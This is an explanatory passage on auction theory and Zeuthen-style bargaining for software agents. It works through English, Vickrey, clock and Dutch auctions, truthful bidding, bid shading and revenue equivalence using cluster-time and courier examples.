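# Auctions and the Zeuthen Bargaining Strategy for Coordinating AI Agents

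## Agents, protocols and strategies: the basic ideas

An auction is a set of rules for selling something or assigning a job based on the prices that several parties offer. Bargaining is the process by which two parties look for a deal that both will accept. Economists developed the theory of both for people and firms, and computer scientists later applied it to software agents, which are programs that act for an owner and choose their own moves. The English, Dutch and Vickrey auctions and the Zeuthen strategy recur in that literature. The three auctions are protocols, or sets of public rules, while the Zeuthen strategy is a private way of playing under one particular bargaining protocol.

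Suppose three agents want the same hour on a computing cluster. One acts for a weather-forecasting firm that values the hour at $90, one for a film studio that values it at $70, and one for a university lab that values it at $40. Only one of them can have the hour, and the cluster's operator does not know any of these values.

Elsewhere in the city, two couriers, each represented by an agent, both have parcels for the north side and the south side. The northern round trip is 10 km and the southern one is 6 km, so each courier would drive 16 km alone. If one takes all the northern parcels and the other all the southern ones, the first saves 6 km and the second saves 10 km. Both gain from this split, but each would rather take the southern route.

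### Protocol and strategy

The cluster's operator might announce a protocol, or set of rules, under which each agent may send one sealed offer, the highest offer gets the hour, and the winner pays what it offered. The film studio's programmer might then write an agent that always offers three-quarters of what the hour is worth to the studio. This is the agent's strategy, which the studio can keep private. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, compare the protocol to the rules for moving the pieces in chess and the strategy to the way a player picks the next move. (Network engineers also use "protocol" in a different sense, for the format of messages between computers.) According to Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, a protocol has to specify which moves are legal given what has happened so far,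 when the process ends, and what the outcome is.

The operator can enforce a protocol, for instance by rejecting a late offer, but cannot enforce a strategy, which is part of somebody else's program. A guarantee about a Vickrey auction therefore depends on what self-interested agents will do under its rules. For the Zeuthen strategy, we must also ask whether an agent's owner would choose it at all, since the bargaining rules allow many others.

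In an English auction, the bids rise until nobody will go higher. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until a bidder accepts it. In a Vickrey auction, the bidders submit sealed offers, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest offer. The Zeuthen strategy is used in the monotonic concession protocol, in which two agents bargain in rounds. In each round, each agent either improves its offer to the other or keeps it unchanged, and if neither improves its offer, the talks fail. The Zeuthen strategy determines which agent should concede next by comparing how much each has to lose from failure.

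Endriss distinguishes the two families by the number of participants. An auction is one-to-many, with an auctioneer facing several bidders, while bilateral negotiation is one-to-one. *Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, instead distinguishes them by what they can settle. Auctions only allocate goods, whereas negotiation can settle any matter of common interest, though simple forms of the two are hard to tell apart. The number of participants matters more for what follows. On the cluster, the studio's $70 puts pressure on the forecaster because the operator can sell to the studio instead. The couriers have no other party to turn to, so if their talks fail, each drives the full 16 km. The bargaining literature calls this fallback the conflict deal.

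### Values, and what counts as doing well

An agent's valuation, or value, is the most it would pay for an item. In the cluster case, the three agents' values are $90, $70 and $40. An agent's utility is its value minus what it pays. If the forecaster gets the hour for $75, its utility is $15; at $95 it would be minus $5. The two losers pay nothing and have a utility of zero. For a task, an agent's valuation is the least it would accept for doing the job. *Consenting Agents*, a 1993 lecture by Rosenschein and Zlotkin, defines the utility of a task-sharing deal as the cost of the agent's original work minus the cost of its work under the deal. The courier who goes south therefore has a utility of 10, and both couriers have a utility of zero under the conflict deal.

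Values are private when each agent needs the hour for its owner's own job. The forecaster would then learn nothing about its own $90 value from finding out that the studio's is $70. If all three agents instead mean to resell the hour next week at a price nobody yet knows, the values are common, because the hour is worth the same to everyone and each agent has only an estimate of that worth. Many real cases fall in between. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), William Vickrey, the economist after whom the auction is named, mentions wholesalers who buy a lot to sell in one shared retail market. For them, judging what the lot is worth to themselves is nearly the same task as judging what others will think of it. Vickrey's main results assume private values.

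A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the other agents do. Under Vickrey's rules, the forecaster's dominant strategy is to offer exactly $90 (the proof comes with the English and Vickrey auctions), and it can work this out without guessing what the studio will do. If the winner instead pays its own offer, the forecaster no longer has a dominant strategy. Offering $90 then guarantees a utility of zero. Offering $75 leaves $15 if it wins, but whether it wins depends on what the studio and the lab offer.

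For such cases the usual standard is the Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Each agent has a rule that turns its value into an offer, and each rule does best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' values and given the rules the others use. Vickrey pictured it as a parlour game. Every player draws a value from a deck whose composition all the players know, looks only at that one card, and bids; an equilibrium is a set of bidding functions, one per player, such that no player can raise its expected gain by changing its own function alone. (When the players have nothing to guess about one another, the same condition is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, which matters for bargaining.)

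The parlour game shows how much this standard assumes. The three cluster agents would need to agree on the odds that the studio's value is high, and somebody would have to work out the functions, which Vickrey found extremely difficult in all but the simplest cases. A dominant strategy requires neither, which is why it interests people who build agents.

### What a good protocol should achieve

An outcome is efficient when the total value is as large as possible. On the cluster, this means the forecaster gets the hour. The price does not affect efficiency, because the operator receives whatever the forecaster pays.

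One trip north and one trip south are enough to deliver all the parcels, so any sensible deal between the couriers cuts their total driving from 32 km to 16 km. They could divide the 16 km saved as 10 and 6, or one courier could do all the driving and save nothing while the other saves 16. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that a maximal sum can be divided in different ways, and that negotiation starts with this division because every agent wants a bigger share. They give priority to a weaker test, Pareto optimality, which a deal meets if no agent could do better without another doing worse. They put this test first because no owner will accept a loss merely to raise the total for everyone.

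Individual rationality means that taking part leaves no agent worse off than staying away. An auction is individually rational if the winner never pays more than the item is worth to it. If the operator charged every bidder a $5 entry fee, the studio and the lab would each lose $5, and the auction would no longer be individually rational. The lopsided courier deal only just meets the condition, since the courier who drives everything covers the same 16 km as before. Endriss requires individual rationality by allowing only agreements in which neither side's utility is negative.

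A protocol is incentive compatible when reporting the truth, here 90, 70 and 40, is in each agent's own interest. It is strategy-proof, which is a stronger property, when reporting the truth is a dominant strategy. If the operator gives the hour away to whichever agent names the highest value, the protocol is not incentive compatible, because the lab's agent has a reason to name a million dollars. If the winner must pay the value it names, all three agents have a reason to name too little.

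Requiring honest reports does not limit what a protocol designer can achieve. This follows from the revelation principle, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein take from game theory. Whatever a designer can achieve with an indirect protocol, they can also achieve with one that asks agents for their values directly and gives them no reason to lie. The operator asks each agent for its value and then plays the strategy the agent would have played itself, so an agent gains nothing by misreporting. Zlotkin and Rosenschein acknowledge that this makes the agents simpler but may make the mechanism more complicated.

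### One designer or many

If the university owned all three cluster agents, it could simply program each one to report its value honestly, then give the hour to the job worth $90 and charge nobody anything. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call research on systems of this type distributed problem solving. A single body can shape every agent's preferences at design time, so a researcher who finds a way of acting that is good for the whole system can impose it. In what they call multi-agent systems, the agents come from separate designers, and each agent serves its own designer's welfare. Nobody can program all three agents to report honestly, so the rules have to make the desired behaviour serve each designer's interests.

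They add that this is a distinction between research agendas more than between machines. A single firm may have its own agents compete because competition improves the overall result, and agents with different owners may share information because it suits them both. So an observer could find the two kinds of system hard to tell apart.

The telephone example in Rosenschein and Zlotkin's lecture shows what happens when a protocol doesn't account for incentives. A phone collects bids from three long-distance carriers, gives the call to the lowest bidder, and pays the winner its own bid. MCI could carry the call for 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23. MCI's computer has no reason to bid 18, and may bid 21 if it predicts that no rival will bid below 22. If AT&T bids 20, AT&T gets the call even though MCI could carry it for less. The carriers also have a reason to spend money on predicting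 one another's bids, such as by finding out whose switching stations are out of service, rather than on making calls cheaper. Paying the winner the second-lowest bid removes the reason to bid above cost and the reason to predict rivals' bids.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin concede that the customer then pays a premium, 20 cents where the lowest bid was 18. That seems too generous to the older rule, because MCI had no reason to offer 18 under it.

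Some researchers have instead proposed "social laws" for artificial agents, general rules of behaviour that prevent conflicts before they arise. Zlotkin and Rosenschein object that such laws presuppose a designer with full control. If everyone else obeys the laws, a single agent may do better by breaking them, and an independent owner will sooner or later build that agent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore require the agreed strategy to be stable, meaning that no designer should gain by departing from it, given how the others behave.

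They imagine this happening at a standards meeting. Representatives of several companies look at a list of protocols with known properties, choose one for a given domain, such as scheduling or routing network traffic, and go home to build their agents. Game theorists who design mechanisms usually want every equilibrium to be a good one, because they cannot tell the players which to choose. Here one good equilibrium is enough, because the representatives can agree to use it.

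This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Zlotkin and Rosenschein also expect their systems to be open, with new kinds of agent arriving all the time. A new agent has no reason to depart from the agreed equilibrium if it knows which one that is, but it was not part of the agreement, so somebody has to tell it.

They also claim that game theory fits machines better than people. Automated agents can be consistent, with "no emotions, no humor, no fears", and while it would be odd to ask a person to fix a strategy in advance, an agent's strategy is just a program. They grant that no machine has the unlimited reasoning power that the theory often assumes. The claim seems fair for a negotiating program written by hand in the 1990s. It is much weaker for an agent that runs on a language model, since its owner cannot extract a utility function from it or count on it to play the same way twice.

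### Where the ideas came from

The bargaining side is the older one. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen was working in his country's social security system when he published a theory of collective bargaining in 1928, according to *Zeuthen, Frederik Ludvig Bang (1888–1959)* (Brems, 2008). It appeared in English in 1930, with a preface by Joseph Schumpeter, who called it a "bold raid into new and difficult country". *Frederik Zeuthen* (Vind, 1996) explains his insight that supply and demand cannot determine a wage when both sides are monopolies, a situation he called economic warfare. John Harsanyi later restated the theory in modern terms of utility and showed that it leads to the same settlement as John Nash's theory of bargaining, according to *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (Bishop, 1964).

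The rigorous analysis of auctions also began with Nash's work of 1950, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) in its background paper to that year's economics prize. The paper credits Vickrey and Harsanyi with extending the analysis to bidders who hold private information. Vickrey's 1961 paper compared the auction types then in use and proposed the second-price rule for sealed bids, though he was not the first to think of it. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces the rule's use to the nineteenth-century stamp trade.

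Artificial intelligence researchers took up these ideas from the 1980s on, at first mostly for machines that cooperated, as in the Contract Net, a bidding scheme for sharing out tasks. Rosenschein and Zlotkin applied them to self-interested agents, and according to Endriss, the names "Monotonic Concession Protocol" and "Zeuthen Strategy" come from their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*. Zeuthen's own work was about bargaining between employers and unions.

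## English and Vickrey auctions: why bidding one's true value is best

Suppose the cluster's operator has another hour to sell the next day. The hour is worth $90 to the weather forecaster, $65 to the film studio and $40 to the university lab, and the operator again knows none of these values. Whether the operator uses an English auction, a clock version of it, or a Vickrey auction, the forecaster should get the hour for about $65, and no agent should gain by acting as if its value were different.

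### The rules

In an English auction, the agents call out bids, each higher than the last. When nobody will go higher, the last bidder gets the item and pays its bid. The seller may set a reserve price, the lowest it will accept. The rules must also specify when the auction ends and what counts as a bid. *Allocating Scarce Resources*, another set of slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, retells the story of a dealer who had arranged with an auctioneer that he was bidding while his overcoat was unbuttoned. He left the room during a sale with his coat open and came back to find that he had bought a Louis XVI sofa. A designer of software agents must likewise decide whether an agent that loses its connection during an auction is still bidding.

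If bids on the cluster hour rise in steps of $5, the lab drops out once the price passes $40, and the studio and the forecaster keep bidding. If the forecaster bids $65, the studio would have to offer $70, so it stops and the forecaster pays $65. If the studio bids $65, the forecaster bids $70 and pays that.

In the clock version, also known as the Japanese auction, the operator raises the price steadily, and at each price every agent either stays in or leaves for good. The last agent remaining gets the item at the price where its last rival left. With steps of $1, the lab leaves at $40 and the studio at $65, and the forecaster pays $65. The operator may or may not announce each exit. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) sets up a version for language models in which the operator does not.

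In a Vickrey auction, each agent sends one bid that its rivals cannot see. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the agents bid $40, $65 and $90, the forecaster, who bid $90, pays $65. A reserve price works like an extra bid from the seller. In *Auctions* (Endriss, 2025), the winner pays the reserve whenever the second-highest bid is below it, so a reserve of $75 would raise the forecaster's price to $75. With a reserve of $95, nobody would get the hour.

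### The proof for the Vickrey auction

Let v be an agent's value, b its bid and h the highest rival bid. If b is above h, the agent wins, pays h and has a utility of v − h. If b is below h, it loses, pays nothing and has a utility of zero. A tie gives one of these two results. The bid determines whether the agent wins, but as Ausubel and Milgrom stress in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, a winning bidder can never affect the price it pays. The agent wants to win when h is below v and lose when h is above v, and a bid of exactly v achieves this for every possible h.

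Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Bidding in Second-Price Auctions*, work through the cases separately, which shows when a false bid costs the bidder money. Suppose the forecaster bids $100 for an hour it values at $90. If the highest rival bid is below $90, it would have won at the same price by bidding $90. If the highest rival bid is above $100, it loses either way. The extra $10 matters only when the highest rival bid is between $90 and $100, and then the forecaster pays more for the hour than the hour is worth to it.

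Now suppose it bids $75. Again, nothing changes if the highest rival bid is below $75 or above $90. If that bid is in between, the forecaster loses an hour it could have bought at a profit.

| Highest rival bid | Forecaster bids $75 | Forecaster bids $90 | Forecaster bids $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | wins, gains $25 | wins, gains $25 | wins, gains $25 |
| $85 | loses, $0 | wins, gains $5 | wins, gains $5 |
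| $95 | loses, $0 | loses, $0 | wins, loses $5 |

In every row, bidding $90 does at least as well as the other bids. The forecaster should therefore bid $90 whether the studio's agent is honest, badly programmed or bidding at random.

Bidding one's true value is guaranteed only to do at least as well as any other bid, and often it does no better. Against bids of $65 and $40, the forecaster gains $25 whether it bids $66, $90 or $1,000. An agent that habitually bids too high can go through many auctions without a loss, and its owner would find nothing wrong in the results until the agent outbids a rival's $95 and pays more than its true value.

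Vickrey considered a third-price rule and concluded that it would not be an improvement, because agents would bid above their values. In the cluster example, honest bids under this rule would give the forecaster the hour for $40. But the studio could bid $100, win, and also pay $40, for a gain of $25. The winner pays less than the highest rival bid, so an agent can gain by outbidding a rival who values the item more. The second-price rule removes this incentive by charging the winner exactly the highest rival bid.

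### Staying in until the price reaches one's value

In the clock auction, an agent chooses at every price whether to stay or leave. Suppose the price is $50 and the forecaster is still in. If it leaves now, its utility is zero. If it stays and plans to leave at $90, it either wins at some price below $90 or ends up with zero, so leaving early cannot be better. Once the price has passed $90, leaving still gives zero, while staying gives a loss if the forecaster wins and zero otherwise. Its best strategy is to stay until $90 and then leave, whatever the others do.

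For the open English auction, *Basic Auction Theory* (Endriss, 2006) gives the matching advice to bid a little more in each round until one wins or reaches one's own value. An agent in this auction has many more options than one submitting a sealed bid. It can react to its rivals, and it can make a jump bid, which raises the price by more than the rules require. Jackson and colleagues state that bidding up to one's value and not beyond is still a dominant strategy, provided the values are private and independent. What an agent learns during the auction does not change its private value.

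The theorem establishes how high an agent should be willing to bid, but it does not prove that small steps are the best way to raise the price. Suppose the studio's agent follows an odd rule and gives up if anyone opens at $50 or more, but otherwise bids up to $65. The forecaster would then do better to make a jump bid of $50 at the start than to raise its bid in small steps and pay $65. The clock auction avoids this problem because the operator sets the steps.

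An agent that plans to drop out of a clock auction at $90 gets the same result as one that sends a sealed bid of $90 against the same rivals, as long as all the bidders fix their exit prices in advance. Economists therefore call the two formats strategically equivalent. On eBay, bidders can enter a maximum and let the site bid for them up to that amount, which brings an English auction close to a Vickrey auction. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that this is still a live auction, since bidders can usually raise their maximum later.

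### What the proof takes for granted

The proof for sealed bids uses seven premises:

- The agent knows its value. The forecaster has to be able to write down the number 90.
- The value is private. If the studio's bid carried news about what the hour is worth to the forecaster, v would change with h.
- The agent values money in the same units as the prize, so its utility is its value minus the payment. An owner who has only $70 to spend does not fit this.
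- There is one item, and winning it does not change what the agent wants or can get elsewhere.
- The bids are independent, in the sense that a change in b leaves h where it was. A rival that has made a deal with the agent breaks this premise.
- The auctioneer is honest and charges a second-highest bid that somebody really sent.
- The agent maximises its own gain and does not care about its rivals' gains. Endriss mentions the antisocial alternative of bidding above one's value to make others suffer. If the studio knew that the forecaster would bid $90, it could bid $89 and cost the forecaster $24.

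An agent's attitude to risk does not matter, because bidding its true value does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the highest competing bid is.

The number of bidders doesn't matter either. *Allocating Scarce Resources* remarks that the argument assumes a large number of them, citing a sale by the New Zealand government. That seems to be a mistake about what a shortage of bidders puts at risk. It can leave the seller with very little money, but it gives no bidder a reason to misstate their value. The proof works unchanged with two bidders, and with one, the reserve price takes the place of h.

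### Turning the auction round for tasks

The same rules can assign a job to the lowest bidder, who receives the second-lowest bid, as in the telephone example. Suppose a shop needs a delivery made, and the agents of three courier firms can do it at a cost of $30, $45 and $70. If all three bid their costs, the first firm makes the delivery, receives $45 and gains $15. The outcome is efficient because the job goes to the firm that can do it most cheaply.

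The proof is the earlier one with the signs reversed. If the first firm asks for $40, it still receives $45. If it asks for $50, the second firm gets the job, and the first firm misses out on a $15 profit. Asking for $20 changes nothing against these rivals, but if a rival had asked for $25, the first firm would have to do a job that costs it $30 for $25. A limit on what the shop is willing to pay works like a reserve price. With a limit of $40, the first firm would receive $40.

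Vickrey considered contracts awarded by sealed bid much more important than ordinary auctions, and he recommended paying the winner the second-lowest price bid. Task auctions among software agents usually have this form too, since the agents compete to do work.

A clock auction also works for tasks. The price starts high and falls, and each agent leaves when the price reaches its cost. The firm with a cost of $70 leaves first, then the $45 firm, and the remaining firm does the job for $45. The price also falls in a Dutch auction, but there the first agent to accept it wins, rather than the last agent left.

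### Information, messages and bid increments

Since every format produces the same winner and nearly the same price, the choice between them depends on other things, such as how much information the agents must reveal. Dastani's *Introduction to Auctions* says that sealed-bid auctions reveal nothing. This is true for the other bidders, but the operator sees every bid. After a Vickrey auction, it knows that the forecaster would have paid $90, and it could use this to set a higher reserve next time. After a clock auction, it knows only that the forecaster's value is at least $65.

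In the clock auction, the winner's agent also never has to work out exactly what the hour is worth. It only needs to be sure, at each price up to $65, that the hour is worth more than that price. With a sealed bid, the agent must commit to a number.

| | English, $5 steps from $5 | Clock, $1 steps from $1 | Vickrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rivals see | every bid | exits, if the operator announces them | no bids |
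| What the operator learns about the forecaster's value | at least its winning bid | at least $65 | exactly $90 |
| Messages from the agents | 13 or 14 bids | 170 answers, or 2 exits | 3 bids |
| Price | $65 or $70 | $65 | $65 |

The clock has two figures because the operator can run it in two ways. If every remaining agent must answer at every price, the lab answers 40 times and the other two answer 65 times each. If silence counts as staying, only the lab and the studio send messages, but each agent must follow the clock while it is in the auction. A sealed bid needs one message per agent and no waiting, which is an advantage when the agents are spread across a slow network.

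*The private value single item bisection auction*, by Grigorieva, Herings and colleagues, proposes a format between the English and Vickrey auctions, in which the operator repeatedly halves the range where the second-highest value must lie. Suppose all values are whole dollars below $128. The operator first asks the three agents whether they would pay $64, and the studio and the forecaster say yes. At $96, both say no. At $80, only the forecaster says yes, so it wins, and the operator only has to find the price. The studio says no to $72, $68 and $66 and yes to $65, which is what the forecaster pays. This takes seven questions and eleven yes-or-no answers, or eleven binary digits. Three sealed bids would take twenty-one, because each number below 128 needs seven. *The communication complexity of private value single-item auctions* (2005), by the same researchers, finds that the bisection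 auction transmits the least data of the three formats when the agents are truthful.

Fujishima, McAdams and Shoham (1999) shorten the clock auction in a different way. In their survival auctions, the agents send sealed bids over several rounds, and the lowest bidders drop out as the rounds proceed. The longest version is strategically equivalent to the clock auction. Shorter versions, including one with only two rounds, lead to the same equilibrium outcome only if the bidders are alike in certain respects.

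Larger bid steps can also speed up an English auction, but they make it less accurate. If the operator accepts only bids of $50, $100 and so on, both the studio and the forecaster would pay $50 and neither would pay $100. Whichever bids first gets the hour, so half the time it could go to the agent that values it less. David, Rogers and colleagues observe in *Optimal Design of English Auctions with Discrete Bid Levels* that nearly all online auctions use fixed bid levels, while the academic literature on auction design deals almost entirely with prices that can take any value. In a sealed-bid auction, which has no such steps, an agent can bid to the cent.

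### Obvious strategy-proofness

The proof for the Vickrey auction holds the rivals' bids fixed, compares the forecaster's options, and then repeats the comparison for other rival bids. A bidder who doesn't reason this way may well think that raising the bid from $90 to $100 improves the chance of winning at little risk. The clock auction doesn't require this reasoning, and *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) defines the difference.

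An agent's honest strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where its action first differs from that of any other strategy, the worst result it can lead to from there is at least as good as the best result the other strategy can lead to. A protocol is obviously strategy-proof if each agent's honest strategy is obviously dominant.

The clock auction passes this test. If the forecaster leaves at $50, it gets zero, while staying until $90 gives it zero at worst. If it stays beyond $90, it gets zero at best, while leaving at $90 gives it zero for certain. The forecaster can make both comparisons without thinking about what the studio or the lab will do.

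Suppose the forecaster's true value is $90 and it considers bidding $100 in a sealed-bid Vickrey auction. The two strategies diverge when it submits its bid, so the test for obvious dominance compares the worst result of bidding $90 with the best result of bidding $100. The worst result of bidding $90 is losing, which gives a utility of zero. The best result of bidding $100 comes when the rivals bid very little, say $10, and the forecaster gains $80. Since 80 is more than 0, the honest bid is not obviously dominant. It is still dominant, because bidding $90 would also have gained $80 against rival bids of $10, but seeing this requires comparing the two bids case by case.

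Li calls this contingent reasoning. He considers an agent that knows the possible results of each strategy but cannot work out which results of one correspond to which results of another, and proves that such an agent can recognise a strategy as dominant exactly when it is obviously dominant. In a Vickrey auction, this agent knows that any bid leads either to winning at a price no higher than the bid or to paying nothing. The same is true in a third-price auction, where bidding above one's true value can be profitable. The agent cannot tell the two auctions apart, so it cannot recognise truthful bidding as dominant in the Vickrey auction. In a laboratory experiment, Li found that people played the dominant strategy significantly more often under obviously strategy-proof rules.

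For a single item and private values, Li proves that every obviously strategy-proof protocol is essentially a generalised clock auction, in which the price may move differently for each agent. The open English auction with jump bids is not obviously strategy-proof, since an agent that jumps to $50 might win immediately. Neither is the bisection auction. When the operator asks about $96, the forecaster's honest answer is no, after which it might still lose and get nothing. If it lied and said yes, it might win and pay as little as $64. The bisection auction therefore saves messages but gives a less transparent guarantee.

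This difference in obviousness also limits the revelation principle, which otherwise lets a designer replace any protocol with one that asks agents for their values directly. Converting the ascending clock auction in this way produces the Vickrey auction, where bidding one's true value is still best but no longer obviously so. This does not matter for agents that can follow the proof, or for a hand-written program, which needs only the instruction to bid its value. It matters for agents whose owners cannot be sure that they will follow the proof or the instruction.

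Li's other main result is that staying in a clock auction until the price reaches one's true value is the best strategy even if the auctioneer may be dishonest. Suppose the operator secretly invents a fourth bidder that stays in until $85. The forecaster then pays $85 instead of $65, but leaving earlier would have given it nothing, so staying until $90 is its best strategy even if it suspects the trick. In a Vickrey auction, a forecaster that expects the operator to invent a second bid of $89 whenever it bids $90 has a good reason to bid less.

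## Dutch and first-price auctions: why bidders bid below their value

In the English and Vickrey auctions, a rival's offer sets the price, so an agent can safely act on its true value. In a Dutch auction or a first-price sealed-bid auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it gains nothing unless it bids below its value. Economists call this bid shading. An agent has to decide how much to shade without knowing what its rivals will bid.

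### The rules

In a Dutch auction, the operator starts at a price higher than any agent would pay and lowers it until an agent accepts and buys the item at that price. The name comes from the flower markets of the Netherlands, where buyers sit in front of a clock and press a button to buy. Endriss puts the trade at Aalsmeer, near Amsterdam, at about 43 million flowers a day. A shop that marks down unsold goods on a published schedule runs a slow Dutch auction. Rasmusen (2006), in *Auctions*, describes Filene's Basement in Boston, where the discount rose from 10 to 50 to 70 per cent as an item stayed on the shelf. Some investment bankers, however, use "Dutch auction" for the second-price sealed-bid format, as Klemperer (2004) notes in *A Survey of Auction Theory*.

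In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each agent sends one bid that its rivals cannot see, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Governments award building contracts this way, except that the lowest bid wins. Both first-price and Dutch auctions can have a reserve price. In a Dutch auction, the operator stops the clock when the price falls to the reserve.

### The same decision in both formats

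In a Dutch auction, the forecaster's whole plan is a single number, the price at which it will accept, even though the auction looks like an English auction run backwards. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (Feffer and Tokarski, 2026) shows how to convert a sealed bid into an acceptance time. If the clock starts at $100 and falls by $2 a second, a sealed bid of b dollars corresponds to accepting after (100 − b)/2 seconds, so a bid of $60 means accepting after 20 seconds. For any set of sealed bids, the matching acceptance times produce the same winner and the same price.

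As the price falls, the forecaster has no reason to wait longer than planned. It learns that no rival has accepted yet, so its rivals' values are probably lower than it feared. But a plan to accept at $60 only takes effect if nobody accepts earlier, so the forecaster already took the lack of earlier bids into account when it made the plan. If the clock reaches $65 with no acceptance, the chances of getting the hour at $60 and at $55 have risen by the same factor, so whichever plan was better before the auction is still better. The only news that could change the plan is that a rival has accepted, and by then the auction is over. For this reason Klemperer calls the Dutch bidder's problem "essentially static".

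Endriss notes that time pressure may still change how people bid in a Dutch auction. A program can fix its number beforehand.

### How much to shade

Vickrey solved the simplest case in 1961. Each of n agents has a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a common maximum M (a uniform distribution), whatever the other values are. All the agents know this, and each is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average gain.

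Suppose every rival bids the same fraction k of its value. A bid of b beats one rival if that rival's value is below b/k, which has a probability of b/(kM). It beats all n − 1 rivals with a probability of (b/(kM))ⁿ⁻¹, so an agent with value v expects to gain

(v − b) × (b/(kM))ⁿ⁻¹.

A higher bid raises the chance of winning and lowers the profit from it. Since k and M only scale the expression, the agent needs the b that makes (v − b) × bⁿ⁻¹ as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b, and so

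b = v × (n − 1)/n.

If every rival bids (n − 1)/n of its value, an agent cannot do better than bidding the same fraction of its own value, so this rule is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Vickrey found that it is the only one.

In the cluster example, suppose the three values come from the range 0 to 100. Each agent bids two-thirds of its value, so the lab bids about $27, the studio about $43 and the forecaster $60. The forecaster gets the hour for $60, and in a Dutch auction it accepts when the clock reaches that price. Endriss describes the intuitive Dutch strategy as waiting "a little bit" after the price has passed one's value, but the forecaster should wait until the price is a third below its value.

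The forecaster's options look like this if the other two agents bid two-thirds of their values:

| Forecaster's bid | Chance of winning | Gain if it wins | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 36% | $50 | $18.00 |
| $50 | 56% | $40 | $22.50 |
| $60 | 81% | $30 | $24.30 |
| $70 | 100% | $20 | $20.00 |
| $90 | 100% | $0 | $0 |

Small errors near the best bid cost little. A bid of $65 would still bring in $23.77 on average.

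The same bids follow from a rule that also works for other distributions. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026), which analyses programs competing for profitable trades on a blockchain, derives the equilibrium bid as the value a bidder expects its strongest rival to have, assuming the bidder's own value is the highest. If the forecaster's $90 is the highest value, the other two lie anywhere between $0 and $90, and the higher of the two averages $60.

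When bidders compete to perform a task, they shade their bids upwards, asking for more than their cost. Suppose the three courier firms from the last section, with costs of $30, $45 and $70, all know that costs range from $0 to $100. They ask for about $53, $63 and $80, and the first firm gets the job for $53. Under the second-price rule it would have received $45.

### Revenue equivalence

With values of 40, 65 and 90, the operator earns $60 from a Dutch or first-price auction and about $65 from an English or Vickrey auction. If the studio's value had been 50 instead of 65, the Dutch and first-price auctions would still have earned $60, but the English and Vickrey auctions only $50. Over many draws, all four earn the same on average. The highest of three values from the range 0 to 100 averages 75, so the winning bid in a Dutch or first-price auction, two-thirds of that value, averages 50.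 The second-highest value, which sets the price in the English and Vickrey auctions, also averages 50. Vickrey calculated that with N bidders and a maximum value of 1, the average price is (N − 1)/(N + 1) in all four auctions.

This is a special case of the revenue equivalence theorem, which Roger Myerson proved in general form in 1981, as did John Riley and William Samuelson at about the same time. Two auctions earn the seller the same revenue on average if they meet the following conditions:

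- The bidders are risk-neutral.
- Their values are private and independent, and come from the same continuous distribution.
- The bidder with the highest value always gets the item.
- A bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing.

Rasmusen gives a short proof. Let G(z) be the chance that a value of z is the highest. An agent with value v that acts as if its value were z wins with probability G(z) and pays p(z) on average, so it gains v × G(z) − p(z). In equilibrium, z = v must be its best choice, which requires that p′(v) = v × G′(v). The average payment starts at zero and grows at a rate that depends only on v and G, and G is the same in every auction that gives the item to the agent with the highest value. The forecaster wins 81% of the time and pays $60 on average when it does, which comes to $48.60 per auction. The price it pays is always exactly $60 in a first-price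 auction and varies around $60 in a Vickrey auction. In an all-pay auction, where the losers also pay their bids, the forecaster would bid $48.60 and the operator would still earn $50 on average.

The theorem is about average prices, and the spread around the average differs between auction formats. With three bidders, Vickrey's formulas give the price a standard deviation of about $13 in a Dutch auction and $22 in an English one. A seller who dislikes risk should therefore prefer the Dutch or first-price format, as Klemperer observes.

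The theorem also compares the formats only at a specific equilibrium, as *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) stresses. If all three agents bid three-quarters of their values as a rule of thumb, a first-price auction would earn $56.25 on average. The theorem doesn't show that real agents will find the equilibrium.

### What an agent must know to shade well

A program that bids in a Vickrey auction needs only its owner's value. To decide how far to bid below that value in a Dutch or first-price auction, it also needs the number of rivals and the distribution of their values. If its owner's value is $90 and rivals' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the equilibrium bid is $45 against one rival, $60 against two and $81 against nine. Suppose there are two rivals, both bidding their equilibrium amounts. A bid of $60 gains $24.30 on average. If the program's estimate is nine rivals,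 it bids $81, wins every time and gains $9. If its estimate is one rival, it bids $45, wins 46% of the time and gains $20.50 on average.

These mistakes can also send the hour to the wrong agent. If the studio's agent thinks it has nine rivals and the forecaster's agent thinks it has only one, the studio's agent bids $58.50, the forecaster's bids $45, and the studio gets an hour that was worth $25 more to the forecaster.

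The distribution of values also matters. Suppose all three values were drawn uniformly from the range $60 to $100. The forecaster would still have a value of $90 and two rivals, but the higher of two values between $60 and $90 averages $80, so it should bid $80. A programmer who hard-codes a bid of two-thirds of the agent's value is assuming a particular number of bidders and a particular distribution of values.

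Sometimes a bidder has to randomize its bid. In an example from Rasmusen, each of two bidders has a value of either 10 or 16, with equal odds. A bidder with a value of 10 bids 10. If a bidder with a value of 16 always made the same bid, its rival could beat it by bidding slightly more, so in equilibrium it picks a random bid between 10 and 13. The seller earns 11.5 on average, the same as in an English auction, but the agents need a random number generator.

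### When the rivals are not alike

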